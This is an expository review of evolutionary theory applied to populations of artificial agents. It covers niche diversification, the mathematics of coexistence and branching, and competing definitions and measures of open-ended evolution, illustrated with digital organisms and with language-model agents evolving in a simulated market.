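# Niche diversification and open-ended evolution among artificial agents

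## What it takes for artificial agents to evolve

Evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of a population from one generation to the next. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but it does not depend on cells or DNA, so populations of software can also evolve. A computer program can copy itself with occasional errors. Engineers can copy the best of a batch of neural networks and discard the rest. A company can run many versions of an AI assistant, drop the ones that lose money and model new versions on the ones that make money.

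In such a population, one successful type may displace all the others. The population may instead split into several types that persist side by side because each lives off something different, which is called niche diversification. Evolution may stop producing new kinds of agent after a while, or it may keep producing them. Researchers call the second case open-ended evolution, though they disagree about what should count.

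### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

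Lewontin stressed that natural selection requires very little. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. Resources do not have to be scarce either. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that Lewontin's 1970 wording is slightly too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring they have. It is therefore enough for the trait to be heritable, and Lewontin's own later version requires only that. Godfrey-Smith also noted that variation need not be random, so an engineer or a language model that proposes sensible changes can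 supply it. He added that either nature or a person can do the selecting. The difference matters for control, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, separate human "breeding" of AI systems from an uncontrolled "ecosystem". Culling alone is not enough, because a firm that switches off its worst models and never copies the better ones raises the average only once.

The clearest example of an evolving artificial agent is the digital organism, a program that copies itself into free memory. This copying provides heredity. The experimenter adds variation by building in copying errors that occasionally change an instruction. Because processor time and memory are limited, programs that need fewer steps to copy themselves leave more copies, so selection occurs without the experimenter having to score the programs.

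A neural network usually does not copy itself, so something else must copy it. The network is a large set of numerical weights that determine its output for each input. In the algorithms that *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes, a program scores a population of networks on a task, keeps the best performers and makes the next generation by adding random noise to their weights. The networks inherit their weights, the noise creates variation, and the score determines which networks are copied. Inheritance can also take looser forms. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats training a new model on an older model's output as asexual reproduction, and merging two models' weights as the counterpart of sex.

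Agents built on a language model can evolve without any change to the model's weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model before each task. The agents earned a simulated currency by answering arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, and the language model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and were told nothing about how the market paid. The population still evolved because the prompts varied, new prompts resembled their parents, and profit determined which prompts became parents.

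The same experiment shows the difference between genotype and phenotype. The genotype is what a copy inherits, in this case the prompt. The phenotype is the behaviour that the prompt produces, in this case how often the agent answers correctly and how many tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) it uses. Selection acts on the phenotype. Payment depended on answers or token counts, never on the wording of a prompt, but the wording changed as a result. A lineage is a line of descent from one ancestor. Each new prompt had a single parent, so Pilgrim and colleagues could trace every agent in the last round back to one of the twenty founders.

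### How one type takes over and how several can stay

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment. It has to be a rate because how soon a type reproduces matters as well as how many offspring it has. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two types that both split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The faster type doubles daily, while the slower one grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, even though every individual has the same number of offspring. Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin recounts test-tube experiments by Spiegelman's group in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. Ordinary strands and a certain mutant both doubled every minute, but in the presence of a chemical that interferes with the copying, the ordinary strands took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant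 to ordinary strands grows about 42,000-fold in an hour.

When the descendants of one successful variant take over in this way, biologists call it a selective sweep. Suppose that a variant makes up a share *p* of the population and leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one that its rivals leave. Its share then rises in each generation by

Δ*p* = *sp*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *sp*),

which is small while the variant is rare, largest when the two sides are about equal, and small again near the end. With a ten per cent advantage (*s* = 0.1), the variant needs about 96 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99.

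Types also rise and fall by drift, which is change caused by chance differences in which individuals leave copies in a finite population. Gilestro gives the example of a small village where rare surnames die out although nothing selects against them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with no market, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of the new ones at random. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained, so a fall in the number of lineages does not prove selection. Accuracy in these unselected populations rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs the change was not statistically significant, but it may indicate a bias in the mutations, because a language model that rewrites a prompt may tend to elaborate it.

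A niche is the set of resources, tasks or opponents that lets a type persist in a population. In a market where some customers pay for correct answers and others pay for cheap ones, careful agents and terse agents could each have a niche. If all the customers want the same thing, the two types compete for a single niche, and the type that does even slightly better eventually drives out the other. This is called competitive exclusion. Lewontin gives the example of two kinds of evening primrose pollen that compete for the same ovules. One has an advantage of 2.7 to 1, and if nothing opposes that advantage, the gene for the other becomes ten times rarer within 2.3 generations. Lewontin's general rule is that selection among individuals with one copy of each gene cannot keep two types in a stable balance unless their fitness depends on how common they are. The rule applies to most artificial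 agents, since each has one copy of its code, weights or prompt.

Negative frequency dependence, in which being rare is an advantage, keeps the losing type from dying out. Some tobacco plants carry self-sterility genes, which make a plant reject pollen that carries the same version of the gene as its own. Few plants reject pollen with a rare version, so that version spreads until it is no longer rare, and the population settles with all versions equally common. Separate niches can have the same effect. As careful agents multiply, they compete with each other for the same customers, while the few terse agents have the bargain hunters to themselves.

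Agents can also change the niches their successors will live in, as beavers do when they build a dam. Biologists call this niche construction. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sees an example in text written by language models, which becomes part of later models' training data. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another example, AI agents that alter the codebases and training infrastructure around them.

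### Three meanings of "diversity"

The word "diversity" covers three different things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Diversity can mean coexistence, with several types in one population at the same time. Gilestro measures this with a standard statistic from population genetics, *H* = 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i*. *H* is the probability that two random draws from the population are different types. It is zero when there is only one type and 0.75 when four types have equal shares. Under drift alone, the expected value of *H* shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per generation in a population of *n*, so in a population of 200 it halves in about 138 generations. If coexistence lasts much longer than that, something must be maintaining it.

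Diversification can also mean divergence, where separate populations become different from each other. Pilgrim and colleagues compared a market that fined agents for wrong answers with one that charged them for each token. From the same starting point, agents in the market with fines ended with an average accuracy of 94 per cent and used 443 tokens on average, while those in the market with token charges ended at 10 per cent and 160 tokens. No single population had split into these two kinds, although the agents from both markets might give that impression if they were pooled. In the market that charged for tokens, the leading lineage made up 93 per cent of the final population on average, and in eight runs out of ten every surviving agent descended from one founder. The market that fined errors kept about five founding lineages, but this is weak evidence of separate niches, because different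 lineages can do the same job and the prompts that evolved there favoured the same careful, step-by-step manner.

The remaining sense is novelty, a continuing supply of new types over time. It is the closest to open-endedness, which *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as systems continuing to improve instead of settling at a fixed endpoint. Novelty and coexistence can each occur without the other. The tobacco genes can stay in balance indefinitely with nothing new appearing. If each new type sweeps through the population before the next one arises, the population keeps changing but hardly ever contains more than one type.

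A language model can keep producing valid variants of a program while producing few new structures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so that selection played no part. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited. A conventional operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one, showed nothing comparable. The programs were written in a tiny programming language for steering an agent around a grid, and larger languages may allow more new structures.

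### Selection between models and training within one

Most AI training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all of a network's weights to reduce its error on the training data. The network often adapts very well, but only one model exists at each step, and each version overwrites the last. Without a population, variants cannot coexist, and none can spread and displace the others. Dalla Riva calls this process "developmental optimisation", closer to the growth of a single organism than to the evolution of a species. On this view, the things that can evolve are whole trained models and their lineages.

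Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that adaptation can happen without a population. At one combination per second, a lock with 23 letter wheels would take around 10²⁵ years to open by pure guessing, but only about ten minutes if each wheel stayed in place once it showed the right letter. This process involves only one lock, and nothing reproduces or dies. Arthur treats natural selection as one special case of such cumulative processes and discusses neural networks as another. So we can't conclude that a population evolved just because a system has become good at something.

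Evolution and gradient descent are arguably not sharply distinct. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that a standard equation for the change in a population's average trait is a form of gradient ascent on fitness, and cites a proof by Kucharavy and colleagues that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent, in a limit, to stochastic gradient descent. This mathematical similarity is real, but it concerns the direction in which adaptation moves, and a population's average trait doesn't show whether the population has split. A population of half terse and half long-winded agents can have the same average as one in which every agent is middling.

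Training can be one stage of a population process. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes an inner loop, in which individuals learn but their offspring do not inherit what they learned, inside an outer loop of selection between individuals. Software can drop that restriction, because a copy of a trained model keeps its training. This is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired traits. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models its effect in a changing environment where only one lineage already behaves in the best way. If that lineage starts out rare, selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread it. If the other lineage can learn and pass on its learning, the delay no longer depends on rarity. Eliminating 99 per cent of the lost growth takes 223 generations if learning closes 1 per cent of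 the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and 22 if it closes 10 per cent. Both lineages can then survive because the learning lineage comes to behave like the other.

Dalla Riva also describes when families of models would count as a Darwinian population. Descendants must inherit substantial structure from their parents (weights, architecture, data or training recipe), lineages must differ through such inherited changes, and developers must be more likely to copy or build on a model when the whole model succeeds in use. Dalla Riva finds the assumptions of the full theory more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market. The theory also assumes that a model's fitness does not depend on which other models are present. This excludes the negative frequency dependence that could maintain several types, so the theory can predict which single solution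 selection favours but explains little about niches.

The remaining questions depend on evidence rather than definitions. When does a population of copies split into lasting types, and when does one type take over? Does a split last after the experimenter stops protecting it? Can new types keep appearing, and how would an observer tell? Do findings from microbes and small programs apply to agents whose mutations a language model writes? Do the models that companies deploy form an evolving population, and if so, what does that mean for the people who have to keep them under control?

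## Mathematical models of when one population splits into several

A simple source of negative frequency dependence is a fixed payment shared equally by all the agents doing the same task. Suppose 14 agents choose between two tasks, one paying 100 per round and the other 40. If all of them do the first task, each earns about 7.1, and one that moved to the second would earn 40. The incentive to move disappears when ten agents do the first task and four do the second, because everyone then earns 10. An agent that switched to the first task would earn 100/11, or about 9.1, and one that switched to the second would earn 40/5, or 8.

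No other division of the 14 agents is stable. If the split is eleven and three, each member of the larger group earns 9.1 and could earn 10 by switching tasks. The groups therefore end up in the same proportion as the payments, and agents on the better-paid task earn no more than the others. Some evolutionary algorithms deliberately divide rewards this way, a technique called fitness sharing.

The size of the population limits how many tasks can support a type. A third task that pays 5 would remain an empty niche, because each of the 14 agents already earns 10. Agents would gain by taking it up only once more than 28 of them shared the first two tasks, because their average income would then be below 5.

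### The replicator equation

Agents in an evolving population do not have to choose their task. A type can grow simply because its members leave more copies. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, describes this process:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − φ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the population, *f*ᵢ is its fitness, and φ is the population's average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) sets out the equation for large populations whose members meet at random and play a game, so each type's payoff depends on how common the other types are.

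In the sharing example, let *x* be the share of agents that do the first task. Each of them earns 100/(14*x*), and each of the others earns 40/(14(1 − *x*)). The average is always 10, because 14 agents divide 140 between them. Putting these values into the equation gives

d*x*/d*t* = 10(5/7 − *x*)

as long as both types are present. The share rises when it is below 5/7 and falls when it is above, and 5/7 of 14 is ten agents. If the population starts half and half, agents on the first task earn 14.3 and the others 5.7, so the first type leaves more copies until the difference is gone.

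Some interactions between two types do not let both survive. If every agent on the first task earned 100 and every agent on the second earned 40, regardless of their numbers, the first type would dominate and take over the population. If each type does better the more common it is, whichever type starts above its threshold share takes over. Programs that can trade only with programs using the same message format would behave like this. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, unless the two types always do equally well, such games have only three possible outcomes: dominance, takeover by a type that depends on the starting mix, and stable coexistence. They also note that any stable resting state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no individual gains by switching alone, which is why the switching test above gave the right answer.

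The replicator equation only describes how the shares of existing types change, so a model has to include mutation to explain where a second type comes from.

### How a single type can split

Adaptive dynamics is a method for following a population through a long series of small mutations. *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) develops a version in which individuals differ in one continuous trait, such as the amount of computation an agent spends on a question. Individuals reproduce asexually, and offspring inherit their parent's trait except for an occasional small mutation. Mutations are so rare that the population settles before the next one arrives.

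The invasion fitness *s*(*y*, *x*) is the long-run exponential growth rate of a rare mutant with trait *y* in a settled population where everyone else has trait *x*. While the mutant is rare, the residents alone determine the conditions it meets. If its invasion fitness is negative, the mutant dies out. If it is positive, the mutant can spread, although chance may still eliminate it while it has few copies. A settled population neither grows nor shrinks, so *s*(*x*, *x*) = 0.

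The slope of *s* with respect to *y*, measured at *y* = *x*, determines the direction of evolution. When the slope is positive, mutants with a slightly larger trait value replace the residents. Such replacements continue until the population is close to a trait value where the slope is zero, which Geritz and colleagues call a singular strategy, *x*\*.

It is natural to think that evolution must stop there, at a peak of fitness. But whether small steps lead a population to *x*\* and whether the population can stay there are separate matters. The population gets there if the slope points towards *x*\* from both sides. It stays if nearby mutants do worse than the residents. When the first condition holds and the second fails, *x*\* is an evolutionary branching point. In symbols, with the derivatives taken at *y* = *x* = *x*\*, the conditions for branching are

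∂²*s*/∂*y*² > 0 and ∂²*s*/∂*x*² > ∂²*s*/∂*y*².

The first inequality makes *x*\* a fitness minimum, so mutants on both sides can invade. The second ensures that the population reaches *x*\*.

Selection can lead a population to a fitness minimum, *x*\*, because the fitness curve changes as the population moves. While the whole population is on one side of *x*\*, mutants closer to it do better. Once the population reaches *x*\*, competition is strongest there, and mutants on either side do better. Two types *x*₁ and *x*₂ close to *x*\* can then each grow when rare, so neither can eliminate the other. Geritz and colleagues show that the fitness of a further mutant *z* is proportional to (*z* − *x*₁)(*z* − *x*₂), which is positive only outside the pair. Each successful mutant therefore lies outside the pair and displaces the resident that is now in the middle, so the two branches move apart.

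For a population to split, mutations must be small but not infinitesimal. Two types can invade each other only within about one mutation's distance of *x*\*, and a population moving in infinitesimal steps would approach *x*\* without ever reaching it. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) gives equivalent conditions for branching and also notes that the differential equation for infinitesimal steps does not reach a singular point in finite time. The equation can therefore describe how a population approaches a branching point, but not how it splits.

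### The standard competition model

*On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation* (Dieckmann and Doebeli, 1999) applies this method to competition for resources. Its example trait is a bird's beak size, which determines the size of the seeds it eats. An artificial counterpart would be the length of an agent's answers in a market where customers want different lengths.

The model needs two bell curves. One gives the carrying capacity, the number of individuals with trait *x* that the environment can support when nobody else is there. With the best trait value set to zero, it is

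*C*(*x*) = *C*₀ exp(−*x*²/2*K*²),

where *K* measures how widely the resources are spread. The other curve gives the strength of competition between individuals with traits *x* and *y*,

*a*(*x* − *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2*A*²).

Identical individuals compete at full strength, and *A* measures how different two individuals must be before they largely stop competing. A rare mutant *y* among settled residents *x* grows at the rate

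*s*(*y*, *x*) = *r*[1 − *a*(*x* − *y*)*C*(*x*)/*C*(*y*)],

where *r* is the growth rate in an empty environment. The fraction compares the competition that the mutant meets with the numbers that its own resources could support.

The slope of this expression at *y* = *x* is −*rx*/*K*², which always points towards zero. The slope does not depend on the width of competition, because the competition curve is flat at its top and a tiny difference between two individuals barely reduces their competition. Every population therefore evolves towards the trait with the richest resources, whether or not it later splits. *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (2010) makes the same observation about a wider class of curves that includes the bell-shaped ones.

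Once all the residents are at zero, a mutant at distance *y* meets competition of exp(−*y*²/2*A*²) times full strength, and the ratio of the capacities, *C*(0)/*C*(*y*), is exp(*y*²/2*K*²). Multiplying the two gives

*s*(*y*, 0) = *r*[1 − exp(−(*y*²/2)(1/*A*² − 1/*K*²))].

This is positive only if 1/*A*² is larger than 1/*K*², that is, only if *A* is smaller than *K*. The population splits when the range of resources is wider than the range over which individuals compete.

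With *K* = 2, a mutant at *y* = 1 has a carrying capacity about 12 per cent below the maximum. If *A* = 1, it escapes about 39 per cent of the competition, which more than makes up for the loss. Its growth rate is about +0.31*r*, and the population branches. If *A* = 3, it escapes only about 5 per cent of the competition, its growth rate is about −0.07*r*, and the population stays at the optimum as a single type.

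Dieckmann and Doebeli checked the prediction by simulating each birth and death in a population with *K* = 1, *A* = 0.4 and room for 500 individuals at the optimum. The population moved to the optimum and then split in two. When they added sexual reproduction with random mating, the population did not split for any values of *K* and *A*, because parents from opposite ends kept producing offspring in the middle. A split became possible again once individuals could evolve a preference for mates like themselves. Most artificial agents have a single parent, so this obstacle does not usually arise. Merging the weights of two specialist models might recreate it, if the merged model is a mediocre generalist.

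A population can split more than once. *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics in individual-based models* (2023) simulates a similar model, in which the birth rate rather than the carrying capacity follows a bell curve. The population first splits symmetrically about zero and much later splits twice more. The later splits are lopsided because the inner branches have competitors on both sides.

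### How many types a set of tasks can support

Resources, like tasks, are often discrete rather than continuous. Geritz and colleagues modeled three habitat patches, each with room for the same fixed number of individuals. The best trait values for the three patches are −*d*, 0 and *d*, and survival falls off along a bell curve of width σ as an individual's trait departs from the local best. Offspring land in patches at random, so a type cannot stay in the patch where it does well.

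The single generalist at zero is stable as long as the variance of the three optima, 2*d*²/3, is smaller than σ², which means *d*/σ must be below √1.5, or about 1.22. Above that value the generalist splits into two types, which share the middle patch and have one outer patch each. When *d*/σ passes 2.10, one of the two types splits again, leaving a specialist for each patch. If the patches stand for tasks, the model predicts generalists where the tasks are similar enough for one agent to do them all tolerably well, and specialists where they are not.

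Three specialists can coexist when *d*/σ is at least 1.93, but between 1.93 and 2.10 a population that evolves by small mutations stops at two types. This matters for artificial agents because their mutations can be large. At *d*/σ = 2, the model's equations predict that a middle-patch specialist produced by a single large mutation would grow by about 2 per cent per generation, so it could establish itself where small mutations fail. A population with one or two lasting types may therefore not have filled every available niche.

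The number of niches has an upper limit. Every type that persists must have a long-run growth rate of exactly zero, so each type adds one equation that the environment must satisfy. Geritz and colleagues conclude that *n* types can generally coexist only if at least *n* independent features of the environment, such as the abundances of different resources, respond to the population. If agents affect one another through a single quantity, such as a shared budget that sets everyone's growth, only one type can last and the population cannot branch.

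Branching also requires a mutant's fitness to depend nonlinearly on its trait, but in the sharing example the dependence is linear. If an agent does the first task with probability *p* and the second otherwise, its average reward is a weighted average of the two tasks' rewards. When both tasks give 10, every value of *p* yields 10. Selection therefore favors neither a group with ten specialists on the first task and four on the second nor a group of 14 identical agents that each spend 5/7 of their time on the first. Sharing preserves existing specialists, but for specialists to evolve, something else must make part-time work less productive, for example if agents improve with practice or lose time by switching.

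When selection favours neither specialists nor individuals that mix behaviours, chance can decide which remain. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) studies this in the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals either fight for a resource or give way. It takes a case where the stable ratio is half fighting and half yielding, and compares animals that always fight, animals that always yield, and mixers that do each half the time. If a large population starts with equal numbers of all three, the paper's formula gives the mixers about a 51 per cent chance of taking over. Otherwise the mixers die out, leaving the two kinds of specialist. A larger population does not change these odds.

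Specialists are less secure in the long run, because a single mixer that arises by mutation can replace them, with a probability roughly inversely proportional to population size. Specialists have almost no chance of replacing mixers, so Nunn and colleagues expect mixers to prevail eventually if no other types can arise. These probabilities apply to the Hawk–Dove game and may not hold for shared tasks.

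### Cycles in which every type has a predator

Types can also coexist because none of them beats all the others. In rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to the other, so when one type becomes common, the type that beats it can spread. Such relations, which game theorists call non-transitive, occur in nature and among trained game-playing programs.

A cycle does not guarantee that all three types survive. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem for the case where a win adds *b* to a type's payoff, a loss subtracts *a*, and a meeting between two of the same type changes nothing. If *b* is larger than *a*, the population spirals in towards equal thirds and stays there. If the two are equal, it circles indefinitely. If *a* is larger, it spirals outwards, and at each turn one type comes closer to taking over before the next one replaces it.

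In the equation, the shares come ever closer to zero without reaching it, but in a finite population a type that falls to a few individuals soon disappears by chance. The two that remain no longer form a cycle, so one beats the other and the population ends with a single type, even though every type had a predator at the start.

Spatial structure can prevent this. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) modelled three such types on a square grid. Individuals could kill a neighbour of the type they beat, reproduce into an empty neighbouring site, swap places with a neighbour or move into an empty site. With little movement, all three types persisted in rotating spiral waves, each advancing into its prey's territory while its predator advanced from behind. No type was rare everywhere at once, because different parts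 of the grid were at different stages of the cycle.

As mobility increases, the spirals widen in proportion to its square root until they no longer fit on the grid. Reichenbach and colleagues defined mobility as the typical fraction of the grid that an individual explores in one unit of time. When killing and reproduction both happen at a rate of one per unit of time, the threshold is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. All three types survive below this threshold, but above it two die out, and which one remains is random. On a grid of 200 by 200 sites, the threshold corresponds to an exchange rate of about 9, so individuals can move much more often than they fight without destroying the pattern. In experiments with bacteria that Reichenbach and colleagues cite, cyclic dominance was also not enough to maintain all three types without local interaction.

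For artificial agents, "space" can be any restriction on who meets whom. A tournament in which every agent plays every other has no spatial structure, and the theory predicts that it will lose types unless wins outweigh losses or the organisers keep copies of old agents. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of such models, says that survival depends on the structure of the interaction network as well as on mobility. A cycle of three types produces nothing new even if it never ends, because the same types keep replacing one another.

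### Why the splitting comes to an end

The models of branching hold the resources fixed. In the competition model, *K* and *A* stay the same however many types evolve, so the agents can divide the supply but cannot add to it through niche construction. The models also start from a set list of traits that can vary. If the only trait is answer length, a population may split into agents with short, medium and long answers, but no mutation will produce an agent that draws pictures.

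In *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, Doebeli and Ispolatov (2017) examined what happens after many rounds of splitting. They used a competition model with several traits, chose the details of competition at random, and regularly divided an existing type in two to see whether the halves would separate. In one example with three traits, the number of types levelled off at about 30 and evolution almost stopped. When they capped the same system at twelve types, the types' traits kept changing irregularly, at an average speed about 60 times higher. So a population with empty niches can keep changing for a long time, but slows down as they fill.

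The level at which diversity saturates rises exponentially with the number of traits, provided that competition is local enough for types to separate. Doebeli and Ispolatov suggest that an innovation such as flight in birds adds a new trait dimension and sets off another burst of splitting. Diversity could keep growing if new dimensions kept arriving, but the model does not explain how they arise, because the modeller chooses the number of traits before the simulation starts.

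Evolution does not keep slowing down in every model with fixed resources. In *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, Mahadevan and Fisher (2024) simulated strains competing for 50 resources. Each strain had separate rates for consuming each resource and growing from it. They introduced one new strain at a time and let the community settle before adding the next. When the two kinds of rate were only partly correlated, the number of strains leveled off at around ten, but new strains kept replacing old ones, on average one for one, and the chance of a successful invasion stopped falling.

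In Red Queen dynamics, a population must keep adapting just to keep up with adapting opponents. Mahadevan and Fisher extend the term to this kind of turnover, which involves no arms race between predators and prey. The turnover depends on asymmetry, where one strain can affect another more than it is affected in return. When consumption and growth matched perfectly, every successful invasion raised a single score for the whole community. As the score became harder to raise, invasions grew steadily rarer.

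In the simulation's steady state, a strain with random traits had only about a 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ chance of being able to invade, so Mahadevan and Fisher generated only strains that could. They attribute this tiny chance to the bell-shaped distribution from which they drew the traits, and they obtain much higher chances in related models. In another family of models, weakly asymmetric interactions were not enough to keep evolution going at a steady pace. A handful of strains held much of the population, and evolution kept slowing down.

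Even where the turnover lasts, it produces only a weak kind of novelty. The number of coexisting strains can never exceed the number of resources, and every new strain is another combination of the same 50 consumption rates and 50 growth rates. An extinct strain also has a substantial chance of being able to invade again once the community has changed enough.

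## What counts as open-ended evolution and how it is measured

Whether the turnover in Mahadevan and Fisher's simulation counts as open-ended evolution depends on the definition, and researchers use several.

*Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports on a workshop in York where researchers tried to sort out their disagreement over what counts as open-ended. On the loosest definition, a system is open-ended if it can keep producing new organisms instead of settling into a state after which nothing fundamentally new appears. Some researchers also require the most complex organisms to become more complex over time. Others look for growing complexity in the ecosystem, such as food webs that become more intricate even if the organisms in them become no more complex.

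At the workshop, Alastair Channon argued against including complexity in the definition, because nobody could then investigate whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. Wolfgang Banzhaf thought that unbounded novelty was enough. A finite universe cannot hold things of unlimited complexity, but the number of possible novelties grows exponentially with complexity, so in practice novelties need not run out. Guillaume Beslon and David Ackley cared most about major transitions, in which individuals combine into larger individuals, as single cells did to form the first animals. No finite system can have an endless series of these transitions, because each one leaves fewer and larger individuals, so by that standard even life on Earth is not open-ended. The participants concluded that there are several interesting kinds of open-endedness and that anyone who claims it should say which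 kind.

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, start from a rough definition, "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". They also developed a stricter one, which *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) sets out. Variation is a new instance of something that a model of the system already describes. Innovation adds or changes a type or a relationship, so the model needs revising. Emergence requires a concept that the modeller's whole vocabulary lacked. A system is open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation and emergence, so Mahadevan and Fisher's turnover, which is only variation, does not qualify.

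In experiments, the best settings also depend on whether open-ended evolution is measured by size or by number of types. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models in which a fixed function gives an arbitrary score to a pattern of any size, and higher-scoring patterns replace others. Larger patterns can take more forms, so there is usually a better one to find. In a version without space, patterns grew without bound but the population kept little diversity. In a later version on a grid, restricting competition to nearby patterns produced larger patterns. The number of distinct patterns was highest when about 40 per cent of contests depended on how the two contestants combined. When all contests worked that way, patterns stayed small and no type dominated.

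### Definitions that depend on a learner

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's products arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The products are novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

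E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

They are learnable if, whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student following another laboratory's papers. Later papers become ever harder to predict if the student stops reading, but each paper the student reads helps predict the next.

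Observers watch for a limited time, so the definition also allows for open-endedness up to a time horizon. Hughes and colleagues apply this to AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. They call it open-ended with a horizon of one month because its new abilities stop surprising people after about a month of training.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, and they propose a definition based on useful information. The bit-equivalent of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that earns that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

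A row of ten slot machines fails this test however large the payouts are, because specifying one machine out of ten takes at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). An infinite row also fails if the machines' average payouts are independent draws from one distribution, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of plays. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is an endless row of switches. An agent can turn on any finite number of them at once, and each switch that is on adds an unknown amount to the reward, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About one switch in six is worth turning on, so the agent can always gain by learning about more of them. The definition requires a reward, so it suits a trained agent better than a population that evolves without a set goal.

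### Proposed conditions, and who sets the rules of selection

Taylor and colleagues separate the signs of open-ended evolution from the mechanisms that might cause it. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley addressed the causes in 2014 by proposing four necessary conditions, which Hughes and colleagues list:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet that criterion.
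3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with their world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex their phenotypes can become.

Soros later tested the first three conditions in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured circles. A circle can reproduce only if it finds a region that matches its own colour, and by settling there it changes the colours that later circles meet. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2018) reports that Soros removed these conditions in control runs and found strong evidence that change and novelty depended on all three. This shows that the conditions matter in Chromaria, but other systems may work differently.

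*Creativity in Evolution* (Taylor, 2001) distinguishes systems by where their selection rules come from. In extrinsic evolution, the designer fixes a measure of fitness, and the population usually climbs to a peak and stays there. In intrinsic evolution, individuals compete for something they need in order to reproduce, such as computer memory, and what succeeds depends on who else is present. Selection can still be extrinsic when two populations compete. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting programs against lists of numbers, which were rewarded when the programs failed to sort them. The programs improved, but Hillis had set the criteria for success on both sides. By the same reasoning, the language-model agents of Pilgrim and colleagues evolved extrinsically, because the experimenters decided what the market paid for.

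Intrinsic selection does not guarantee much novelty. Tierra, a world of digital organisms, has intrinsic selection, but Taylor found that most innovations in such systems were "more-of-the-same", such as faster code. Taylor used "creative" only for changes like a new sense, the ability to fly or a new kind of individual, and held that evolution can be open-ended without being creative.

### Activity statistics

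In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which use survival as evidence of adaptation. As Dolson and colleagues explain the method, the researcher first decides what to count as a component, such as a gene variant, a genotype or a species. In most applications, each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it is present. A component that lasts has probably been useful, but it may have lasted by luck, so the researcher makes a second, "shadow" run in which random choices replace selection. The researcher then subtracts any activity that also occurs in the shadow run, because it is not evidence of adaptation.

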